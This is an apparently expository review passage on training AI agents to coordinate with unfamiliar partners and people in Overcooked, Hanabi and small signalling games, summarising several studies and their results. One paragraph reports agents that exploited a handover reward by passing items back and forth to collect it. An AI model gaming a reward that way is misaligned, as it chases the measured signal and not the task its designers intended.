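Teiletche and colleagues use descriptions of behaviour to create varied partners. Their system, PopGen, prompts a language model to describe different kinds of cook, such as an "onion-to-pot master". It generates more descriptions than it needs, keeps the best and has the model turn each into a short program. The model then compares recordings of each program's play with its description, and a stronger model suggests corrections.

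Teiletche and colleagues trained one agent with four PopGen partners and others with populations from earlier methods. They then counted what each agent did in a kitchen where someone has to start the pot after loading it. The test partners were scripts that did only part of the job. These are the agents' average counts per game:

| Agent's training partners | Test partner's job | Onions loaded | Pots started | Dishes fetched | Soups served |
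|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Load only | 0 | 0 | 22.47 | 0 |
| Self-play | Load and start | 0 | 0 | 7.96 | 5.55 |
| Self-play | Fetch dishes and serve | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| CoMeDi | Load only | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.89 | 0.03 |
| CoMeDi | Load and start | 0.59 | 0.06 | 2.90 | 1.91 |
| CoMeDi | Fetch dishes and serve | 12.83 | 4.16 | 0.63 | 0 |
| PopGen | Load only | 0.23 | 0.78 | 2.34 | 0.72 |
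| PopGen | Load and start | 0.23 | 0.22 | 10.62 | 8.14 |
| PopGen | Fetch dishes and serve | 5.18 | 4.85 | 0.36 | 0 |

When its partner only loaded the pot, the agent trained with self-play partners fetched a dish more than 22 times per game but never served a soup. It never started the pot, so it had no soup to serve. When the partner also started the pot, it served more than five soups per game. Its training partners had mostly handled onions, so it had learned to handle dishes and little else, and it did almost nothing with a partner who fetched the dishes and served.

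The agent trained with PopGen partners changed jobs according to what its partner left undone, but it served less than one soup per game with the partner who only loaded the pot. It averaged 120.9 across four test partners, compared with 86.3 for the CoMeDi agent. However, results varied widely between training runs, and the CoMeDi agent did better with the two partners who served. PopGen agents trained with populations containing only one or two distinct behaviours scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three behaviours in the population, the worst scores were much higher.

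No people took part in the comparison, and it favours PopGen in some ways. The experimenters defined the test partners by the jobs they do, which is also how a language model tends to describe cooks. The self-play partners were also poor cooks. For all 20 that Teiletche and colleagues examined, the share of recorded actions spent serving soup rounds to zero. Teiletche and colleagues trained their agents for 4 million timesteps in Overcooked, while Strouse and colleagues trained theirs for a billion. The counts therefore illustrate well how a narrow population fails, but they are a weak test of Fictitious Co-Play.

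### Varying the kitchen

An agent can also get variety from its environments. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent only with a copy of itself, but in many different kitchens. Ordinary self-play produces habits that a stranger cannot guess, such as "go to the third cell from the left". Such a habit stops working when the layout changes, so the agent and its copy need rules that work in any kitchen, such as getting out of the way of someone carrying soup. A stranger is more likely to share rules of that kind.

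Jha and colleagues first tried this in a game where two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score by standing on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from each player, so a self-play pair has to settle arbitrarily on who takes which. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trained agents on random arrangements that excluded this one. When paired with agents from other training runs in the fixed version, these agents reached 0.931 of the maximum score, compared with 0.955 for a player that responded perfectly. Agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play did significantly worse, although they had trained on that exact arrangement.

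For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They note that agents in an earlier project, which did not screen out impossible kitchens, coordinated poorly with new partners in new layouts. They kept the five standard kitchens and 100 generated ones out of training and used them for testing. Fictitious Co-Play agents, each trained in a single kitchen, scored zero in all 100 generated kitchens. The cross-environment agents could handle those kitchens, and they also scored higher on average than the single-kitchen agents in the standard five when paired with agents from other training runs.

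Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), although it had not trained in either kitchen. It scored lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchen with a partly random partner and learned to predict that partner's actions. Yet people rated the cross-environment agent the most adaptable, the most consistent and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often.

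Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent adapted to people even when their plans were poor, and gave way even when that lowered the score. E3T may have focused more on the score. Many people sharing a kitchen with a real robot would probably accept a slower dinner for fewer collisions.

### Varying both

Agents trained in many environments can still learn arbitrary rules that unfamiliar partners don't share. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested a game in which there are two goals and both players must stand on the same one. Agents trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation could handle new goal positions, but their scores fell when they were paired with agents from other training runs. Even when the goals move, each pair needs a rule for choosing between them, and separate runs can learn different rules.

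Zhang and colleagues' method, CECP, combines both kinds of variety. It first trains agents by self-play across many generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late copies of six of them, as in Fictitious Co-Play. It then trains a new agent with these 18 partners, again across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried combining the two but did not get good results with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues added a second task, predicting what the kitchen will look like after the next step. Because this depends on what the partner does, the agent has to learn something about the partner. Removing this task clearly lowered scores with agents from other runs.

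The agent also used what it learned. In one Coordination Ring scene, the upper pot holds two onions, the nearer pot on the right holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to use the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last onion. With a barely trained partner, it tended to walk to the upper pot and complete the soup itself.

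Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two test kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. People also rated CECP more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. CECP and Cross-Environment Cooperation had not trained in the test kitchens, but the other four agents had.

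This is strong evidence for combining the two kinds of variety, at least in Overcooked. However, the human test compared only complete systems, so it doesn't separate the effect of this variety from the effect of the prediction task.

### Two people and one agent

Most of these studies pair one person with one agent, but a robot in a home or factory will often join a group. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that training with varied partners is not enough for larger teams. Three cooks can divide the work in many more ways than two, and they may have to complete a long series of handovers before scoring. Agents that learn from the score alone may rarely complete the series, so they get little feedback on which steps helped.

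Sheng and Paleja's method, IBTS, gives an agent a bonus when its action makes a useful move by a teammate more likely in the next few steps. They also tried simply rewarding handovers. In a three-cook kitchen that requires a long chain, this lowered the average score from 105.1 to 48.0 because some agents passed items back and forth to collect the reward. IBTS raised the average from 105.1 to 155.5.

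IBTS uses this bonus and another for variety to build a pool of practice teams. A network then learns to recognise which of these teams the current play resembles. During training, the final agent earns a further reward when play begins to look more like that of a high-scoring team. The agent therefore tries to lead its teammates towards a better plan, whereas most of the other methods only teach an agent to adapt to them.

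Thirty people tested IBTS against MEP and a version of GAMMA built on MEP. Ten played alone with the agents, and 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Each person or team tried three kitchens with each agent. These are the scores in the two settings where IBTS was significantly better:

| Team and kitchen | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, long chain of handovers | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
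| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The other four settings showed no significant advantage, and neither kitchen in the table showed one for both team sizes. With ten people or teams in each condition, the study could easily have missed real differences. GAMMA also scored below MEP in both rows, so sampling partners from a model does not always work better than using the population the model was trained on.

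The game advanced only after everyone had chosen a move, which removed the time pressure that makes real kitchens and roads difficult. Sheng and Paleja also did not allow participants to speak, which removed people's easiest way to resolve a misunderstanding. People in the two-person teams trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

### Does simulated variety cover people?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows how much human behaviour a simulated population covers. Sarkar and colleagues' measure of coverage averages over the partners an agent will meet, so calculating it for people requires a sample of people, which the approach was meant to avoid. Designers therefore use substitutes for this measure. In Fictitious Co-Play, increasing the number of self-play runs from four to 32 raised deliveries with the human proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to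 128 raised them only to 10.8. The first 32 runs may have covered everything useful, or further runs may just have repeated earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured the variety in each population by calculating how much its partners disagreed about what to do in the same situation. CoMeDi's partners scored 0.429, MEP's 0.336, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309 and CECP's 0.299. The CECP agent did best with people even though its training partners disagreed least, so a designer could not have used these scores to choose the best agent. This doesn't show that variety is useless, because the CECP agent also had the advantage of training in many kitchens and on the prediction task.

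Sarkar and colleagues checked which of CoMeDi's eight conventions people followed. Of 5,000 situations that arose in play with people, 2,349 clearly belonged to one convention. Half of those matched the convention that ordinary self-play had found, and three conventions matched none. The rest had no clear match, perhaps because several conventions agree there or because people were doing something outside all eight. No participant followed one convention throughout, which supports training with several.

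Covering the range of possible partners is also likely to be harder in games with more conventions, such as Hanabi. In the challenge run by Dizdarević and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play scored far below off-belief learning when paired with human proxies in two-player games, although neither method used data from human games. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games may require an unrealistically large population of training partners.

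An agent can work well with people without having trained with anyone exactly like them. In these studies, agents trained without human data repeatedly did well with participants they had never met. Zhang and colleagues also found that CECP's internal estimate of a person's skill loosely matched the experience that person reported, although CECP had learned to make such estimates only from simulated partners. Recordings of people also have gaps. Carroll and colleagues, for example, discarded the weakest games. Where recordings exist, a method such as GAMMA can use them to fill some of the gaps in a simulated population.

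This reply is persuasive for average scores in a task like Overcooked, but much less so for rare failures. A frozen simulated partner cannot learn over several weeks that a robot always gives way, and then stop looking before stepping in front of it. Short tests with people would not reveal that problem either. Even if none of 73 participants had provoked a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

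## Using general-purpose language models

The agents trained with many partners or in many kitchens started with no prior knowledge and learned about onions and plates only through their effect on the score. A large language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human text. It therefore learns about kitchens, right of way and Grand Central Terminal before it plays a cooking game. Some researchers think a capable enough language model can coordinate with strangers without a training method designed for that purpose.

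The argument for using language models starts from focal points, which work because people share a background. A language model can use labels that Other-Play has to ignore, such as red paint on one of ten equal levers. Models from rival firms were trained on much of the same text, so they share a background with one another as well as with people. People also write down many of their conventions, in highway codes and guides to card games. A language model can read such a guide, while other agents have to infer the conventions from recorded behaviour.

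Hayler and colleagues found some support for this argument in a guessing game. One card in the guesser's hand is the target, and only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows one of their own cards, and the guesser tries to pick the target. In the harder rounds, the best hint has nothing in common with the target, so the guesser has to reason that the hinter would have shown a different card for any other target. Language models that chose each move themselves did about as well as people had in earlier research, and used the same strategies.

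### Policies written as computer programs

The strongest evidence comes from Chirra and colleagues, who used coding agents. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs and read the results. It doesn't choose moves during the game. Instead, it writes the whole policy in advance:

1. The coding agent receives the rules of the game and a goal, which is to write a policy that scores well with policies written independently by others. Each run gets a differently worded prompt, so that programs cannot coordinate through a quirk of the wording. The agent has no access to the internet or the game's source code.
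2. For up to two hours, it writes programs, tests them in self-play and revises them. It never meets another run's program.
3. It submits the program it judges most likely to work with strangers, even if another scored higher in self-play. That program then plays without any further help from the language model.

Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times per game and paired the resulting programs. These are average scores on four of the six OvercookedV2 layouts, with self-play first and cross-play second:

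| Method | Demo Cook, simple | Grounded Coordination, simple | Test-Time, simple | Test-Time, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 194 / −30 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 / 1 | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 95 / 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 | 214 / 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 | 231 / 218 |

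In Grounded Coordination, the programs score lower than self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, partly because the programs lose 5 points each time they press the button that displays the recipe. In the Test-Time layouts, where cooks have to develop a code as they play, no earlier method in the comparison averaged more than 23 in cross-play.

Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and the best results came from pairing GPT-6 Astra's programs with Claude Fable 5.1's. Programs by weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's averaged only 4 in cross-play on the wide Test-Time layout.

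The models might have read about these layouts during training. When Chirra and colleagues questioned them, the Claude models named all six layouts, but GPT-6 Astra could not name one, and no model could draw any of them exactly. On two new layouts, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents. So memory of the benchmark can't explain most of the result, although general knowledge from human text may well have helped.

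### Familiar ideas in the code

The policies are ordinary code, so researchers can read them to see how they work. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the cook who knows the recipe puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. The cook reuses markers that worked and tries another if nothing happens. If the marker changes after cooking has begun, the partner can treat the change as a correction.

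One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs assigns weights to 17 explanations of what the partner's position and direction might mean, including that they mean nothing. It updates the weights based on how these signals change around deliveries. The set of explanations is like the library of types in ad hoc teamwork, except that a language model wrote it for one kitchen. While testing its programs, Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote partners that used other signals or moved at half speed, in effect creating a small partner population.

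Another of GPT-6 Astra's programs handles a version of the corridor problem. When two cooks block each other, a cook with a finished dish has priority over one with a raw ingredient, who can step into a side bay. If both carry equally important things, the cook in the second seat gives way. If the conflict lasts, a cook running the program gives way regardless of priority, for a partly random time so that two such cooks are less likely to keep mirroring each other. A stranger could make sense of most of these rules, but the seat rule is an arbitrary convention.

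### Hanabi before and after reading a guide

Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the beginner level of a published guide to the conventions that human Hanabi players use. They then tested the programs with the human-trained bots from the challenge run by Dizdarević and colleagues, and with a separate bot that follows the guide. These are the average scores in two-player games:

| Agent | With itself | With other runs | Human-trained bots | Guide-following bot |
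|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

With the guide, Claude Fable 5.1's score with the guide-following bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Even without the guide, its programs did far better with this bot than off-belief learning did. The model had probably learned some of the conventions from its training text. When the models were questioned without the guide, they earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recalling the guide's rules, but only 42 to 75 per cent for applying them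 to worked examples.

The guide also led the programs to use the finesse, a move that depends on another player's reasoning. One player hints at a card that cannot be played yet, and the next player infers that they must be holding the missing card and plays it. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse in 43 per cent of the rare situations that allowed one, compared with less than 1 per cent without the guide.

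The programs still scored below the best neural networks with themselves and with other runs. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that tracks what a long series of hints implies. Their hybrid method therefore trains a neural network by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program's moves:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × average of −log π(*program's action*)

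Here π(*program's action*) is the probability the network gives the move the program would make, and λ is 0.2. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's driving agent used a similar penalty, but with a clone of human drivers in place of the program. The hybrid kept the network's high scores when paired with itself and with other runs, and it outscored both parent methods with both kinds of bot. Paired with the guide-following bot, it scored higher than two of those bots did together.

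This result weakens the case for collecting recordings, at least where people have already written down their conventions. Human knowledge is still needed, because the guide summarises what many people learned by playing.

### When the goal is the self-play score

A more capable model does not necessarily coordinate better with strangers, because it can also use its capability to build private conventions. Chirra and colleagues repeated the OvercookedV2 experiment but told the models to maximise only the self-play score. More capable models then wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. When the goal was to work with strangers, more capable models did that better.

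If a firm rewards its agents only for working with one another, each new model could be harder for outsiders to work with than the last. Instructing agents to prepare for strangers does part of what Other-Play does through its training objective.

### A signal that seems natural

Hayler and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion from nine small games. Some of their models chose each move during play, and others wrote a program in a single attempt. In both cases, the researchers told the model that its partner would be unfamiliar and asked it for a high cross-play score.

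In the game Cat and Dog, Alice can give up 5 points to show Bob the pet, or signal without losing points by using a light whose meaning they have not agreed on. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, then chose "on means cat" and justified it as the usual choice. Playing Bob, GPT-5.2 called the opposite code natural. Each model could give a reason for its choice, even though the two codes conflict.

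Programs written in one attempt failed in the same way. They averaged 9.75 points in self-play but −0.51 with programs by other models. Many assigned "on" to the cat because the cat came first in their ordering. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order is also a poor basis for agreement between partners who use different languages, because in German the word for dog comes before the word for cat.

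Even identical copies of a model may differ in what they treat as natural. GPT-5.2 showed Bob the pet in about 75 per cent of trials, but in about 5 per cent when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. It turned the light on for both animals instead, which gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always took the safe option in the original game.

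Shared knowledge can also create a second focal point that competes with the first. In another game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either choice is sensible, but the two models fail to coordinate when paired.

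### Agreeing on a definition

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and include it in their agents' prompts. Under their handwritten version, a model should avoid any policy that relies on a signal the model could replace with an equivalent one, or on roles that the players could swap. This applies the principle behind Other-Play in plain English, without anyone having to list the game's symmetries.

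With this text in the prompt, every pairing of the models tested in Cat and Dog always took the safe option and scored 5. The text also raised the average score between different models' programs from −0.51 to 4.46, but it helped programs much less in most of the other games.

The definition can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, players can try a signal, see whether it worked and keep using it. GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points without the definition. With it, the model took the safe option every round and scored 50. But its rate of serious coordination failures fell from 16 per cent to zero, so the lower score may be worth accepting where a failure could injure someone.

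Caution can also cause failures. In one game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for too long. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14 per cent of games, and its scores suggest that the bridge collapsed in nearly all of those games. With the definition, the collapses apparently stopped, but 30 per cent of games failed because each player waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues point to a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other.

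### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that Hayler and colleagues mostly tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are older than the best models in the coding study. But newer models can still fail in Cat and Dog. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 took the safe option 74 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol only 11 per cent.

Repeated testing also matters. Chirra and colleagues compared the cross-play scores of programs that models wrote in a single attempt with those of programs they could test and revise:

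| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol, revised | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | GPT-6 Astra, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 88 | 174 | 151 | 191 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 130 | 129 | 132 | 137 |
| Test-Time, simple | 69 | 155 | 119 | 155 |
| Test-Time, wide | 101 | 202 | 185 | 177 |
| Hanabi, no guide | 15.7 | 18.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |

Testing programs in self-play can show that a cook gets stuck or puts food in the wrong place, which may be why it often raised cross-play scores too. It cannot show that a stranger would use a different code. GPT-6 Astra needed this testing less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Even in one attempt, Astra's programs beat the best earlier training method in nine of ten games.

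The task itself probably explains much of the remaining difference. In Grounded Coordination, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs scored 130 with one another after a single attempt, which they could hardly have done without pressing the button. Each press loses 5 points, while a correct dish earns 20. In Cat and Dog, the same model usually chose not to show the pet, which would have used up half of the best possible score. Cat and Dog also ends after Bob's guess, so the players cannot recover from a misunderstanding. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for Grounded Coordination but chose its moves directly in Cat and Dog. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on Cat and Dog, which would have been the most direct test.

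### Agents that can talk to each other

An agent that can send messages can ask what a light means instead of guessing. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination between agents that can message one another in ALEM, a survival game for teams of three. The agents choose each move themselves. They explore, trade, build and fight, and some tasks require them to act at the same moment or finish what a teammate has started.

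Teams of copies of one model earned only about 6 per cent of the maximum reward, averaged over 13 models. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5 per cent of the reward for coordination, about the same as the 17.6 per cent earned by conventional agents after a billion steps of training. GPT-5.4 came second among the language models on the other tasks but earned only 4.2 per cent of the coordination reward, so being good at a game doesn't guarantee that a model can coordinate with others in it.

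When Tessera and colleagues turned off messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent. All six teams they tested that mixed different models scored lower on coordination than the same models had in teams of copies, by 3.3 percentage points on average. For comparison, three of the researchers played one session on the hardest setting and earned 18.9 per cent of the coordination reward in 455 of the 10,000 available steps.

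Talking helps only if the partners understand the words in the same way. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve small mazes alone and then with a copy of themselves. Each copy saw about half of the cells, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone, even though most could solve at least part of a maze when one model received both halves.

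In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave locations as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The mismatch went undetected at first because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in both systems.

The opening message made a large difference. Together, the strong model o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means a complete solution. o3 usually began by defining its coordinates and asking for the missing cells, but it tended to copy its partner's style when the partner began vaguely. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the first message before a weaker model took over, which greatly improved the result. People usually send the first message to an AI system, so an agent that copies the style of a vague request may never find out what the person meant.

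The models in these studies are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The row-and-column mistake is still a useful warning, because it happened even though both partners had the same training and could ask each other anything.

### From bots to people

Chirra and colleagues did not test any people, and they warn against reading their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in real-world settings. Pairs of their Yokai programs outscored pairs of people, but nobody paired a program with a person. The Hanabi bots are more like human partners, but one follows fixed rules and the others imitate recorded play.

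Some of the programs' assumptions may fit software better than people. In one of Claude Fable 5.1's programs for a Test-Time layout, the cook changes its signal if the pot stays empty for 20 timesteps while the signal is complete. A partner program would usually have responded by then. People in Overcooked spend more than half their timesteps waiting, so a person might see the signal change just as they work it out. In a test on this layout, Claude Fable 5.1 found no harmful signal changes with partners that moved at half speed. But the test didn't cover partners that stop altogether, as a person may do to think.

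An engineer can at least find and change that rule, which would be much harder in a neural network. GPT-6 Astra's programs average about 180 lines, short enough for a person to check before a machine uses them. An engineer could learn from the code what the machine does when someone pauses for 20 timesteps, but would still have to watch people to learn how often they pause that long.

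## Whether people find self-play conventions unpredictable

An engineer can read a program that a language model wrote and check its rules against what people do. A network trained by self-play offers nothing to read, and many researchers assume that its habits will baffle a human partner. The assumption combines four claims, any of which could be false:

1. Separate self-play runs settle on different conventions.
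2. Those conventions differ from what people expect.
3. People cannot learn them in the time they have.
4. This mismatch, rather than something else, explains why such agents score badly with strangers.

A designer needs all four before attributing a poor score to conventions. If an agent fails only because it has never seen a plate on the wrong counter, for example, a training method that removes arbitrary conventions does not address the cause.

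### Predictable and legible

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Behaviour is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer can infer the goal from it.

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up the right-hand cup of two standing side by side. A straight reach is what anyone who knew the goal would expect, but at first it looks the same as a reach for the left-hand cup. Swinging out wide to the right is an odd way to pick up a cup, but it shows an observer early which one the arm is heading for.

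In a made-up example, the person expects a straight start with probability 0.6 whichever cup is the goal, and a wide start with probability 0.05 if the goal is the right-hand cup and 0.01 if it is the left. If the person initially thinks both cups are equally likely, a straight start doesn't change that. A wide start raises the probability of the right-hand cup to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 0.83. The person therefore learns more from the less expected movement. Dragan and colleagues argue that legibility matters more than predictability when a person and a robot work closely together.

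Self-play tends to produce agents that follow their own conventions very consistently but are neither predictable nor legible to a newcomer. "Unpredictable" here therefore means unexpected, not erratic.

### Different runs, different habits

Separate training runs often settle on different conventions when a task has several equally good solutions. Some of Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated traffic groups kept left and others kept right. In Hanabi, Bard and colleagues paired agents trained in independent runs, and those teams scored barely above zero.

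A low score for a pair of agents is only indirect evidence that their conventions clash, because the pair can fail for other reasons. Separate training runs also don't always produce different conventions. Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in each of the standard Overcooked kitchens. In Cramped Room, the agents averaged 259 points with copies of themselves and 257 with one another, and in Asymmetric Advantages they averaged 278 in both cases. These kitchens seem to have few good strategies.

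### "Red" means "play your newest card"

The best-known self-play convention comes from *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018), whose Hanabi agents averaged 24.17 points out of 25 with each other. When one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next more than 80 per cent of the time. The convention is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, and a single hint can signal that they should play it.

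Now suppose a person takes one agent's place. The person's newest card is a playable blue 1, and an older card is an unplayable red 4. The agent hints "red". The person concludes that the red card must be playable, plays it and loses a life. The hint is worse than no hint because it misleads the person.

Carroll and colleagues wrote that no human would immediately understand this hint. That is very likely true, but they did not test it, and the rest of the agents' play was less strange than the example suggests. David Wu, who had written a strong rule-based Hanabi bot, studied some of the games for Foerster and colleagues. He reported that the agents also hinted directly at new cards to show that those cards were playable, as people do, and that only a few hints seemed particularly weird to him. This is one expert's impression, and Wu could see the agents' internal estimates of their cards,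 which a human partner could not see during a game.

All of the highest-performing Hanabi agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours to mean "play your newest card", so training can repeatedly produce the same kind of code. But the game's five colours make ten possible pairs, and the rules don't favour any of them, so a partner who knew about the code would still have to find out which two colours it used.

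### What players thought of a learned agent

Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), asked people directly about their partners. They recruited 29 adults, most of whom considered themselves experienced at Hanabi. After a practice game, each participant played three games with an agent trained with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Participants didn't know which agent was which, and the order varied. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

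The difference in score was not significant (p = 0.71), but Hanabi scores vary a lot from game to game, so a study of this size could have missed a real difference. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They said that they trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it, and that it was the better and more reliable player. The only question without a clear winner was which agent demanded more mental effort.

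Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, but all three still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. After the Other-Play agent ignored several hints, another participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

The ten least experienced participants rated the two agents about equally, while the 19 more experienced ones rated the Other-Play agent much lower on teamwork, comfort and how well they understood its intentions. This is consistent with players learning to expect particular conventions as they gain experience.

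The study is weaker evidence on predictability itself. According to MIT's article about the experiment, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable. But the questionnaire instead asked whether each agent was reliable, and Siu and colleagues counted the answer as a measure of predictability. An agent that ignored every hint would be unreliable but easy to predict. The reliability ratings given after individual games depended on the participant's experience and did not differ significantly between the two agents. A clear difference appeared only when participants compared the agents at the end.

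In the larger 2025 experiment, Siu and colleagues did ask whether each bot was predictable. Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents from a set of eight. The researchers combined the answer with five others, on topics such as trust and understanding, into an overall teamwork rating. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, while SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings to each other. SmartBot's lead in the first study may therefore have been partly due to that study's small, experienced group of players, and people evidently do not object to agents just because they are learned.

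Neither experiment tested plain self-play. Other-Play agents should be easier to play with, and the board game club members who tried both kinds of agent did score higher with them.

### The convention gap

Ratings can't show which conventions people and agents use, so Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, look for conventions in the moves. For each card a player plays in Hanabi, they calculate the probability that it won't fit its stack, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually fail.

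*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) introduced a measure that subtracts the actual failure rate of plays from the predicted rate. In its example, five plays have failure probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and one fails. The predicted failure rate is 2.0 / 5, or 40 per cent, and the actual rate is 20 per cent, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A gap over five plays could be luck, but luck averages out over thousands. The paper proves that the gap approaches zero over many games if the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, assuming a fair shuffle and players who use only what they have seen and heard in the game.

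These are the results for pairs of people and for agents paired with copies of themselves. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 points |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 points |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 points |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 points |

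Level 1 agents take hints literally and mostly play cards they know to be safe. People play cards that would seem reckless if hints were taken literally, and these plays nearly always succeed. People rely on unspoken meaning more than agents of any level do, but they averaged 18.52 points per game, while the level 5 agent averaged 24.16.

The difference comes mostly from one kind of hint. When a player plays a card straight after a colour hint that pointed to it, the gap is almost the same for people (40.9 points) and level 5 agents (40.3 points). Both have learned that such a hint means "play this". When the colour hint pointed to a different card, the gap is 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5 agents. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had touched. Under the literal reading, those 193 plays had a 69.6 per cent chance of failure, but 5.7 per cent failed. Level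 5 agents rarely attempt such a play.

The players had been taught to do this. Their games come from an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. One of these conventions, the finesse, calls for such plays. Fukushima and Puphal found the same pattern in a second collection of games, but those games came from the same community. A family playing Hanabi at home would probably interpret a finesse no better than the agents do.

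In this comparison, people use conventions that the agents are unlikely to understand. If an expert tries a finesse with a level 5 agent, the agent will probably miss the signal, and the expert may feel that it is ignoring information. The everyday conventions are similar, however. In the situations that people and agents share, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

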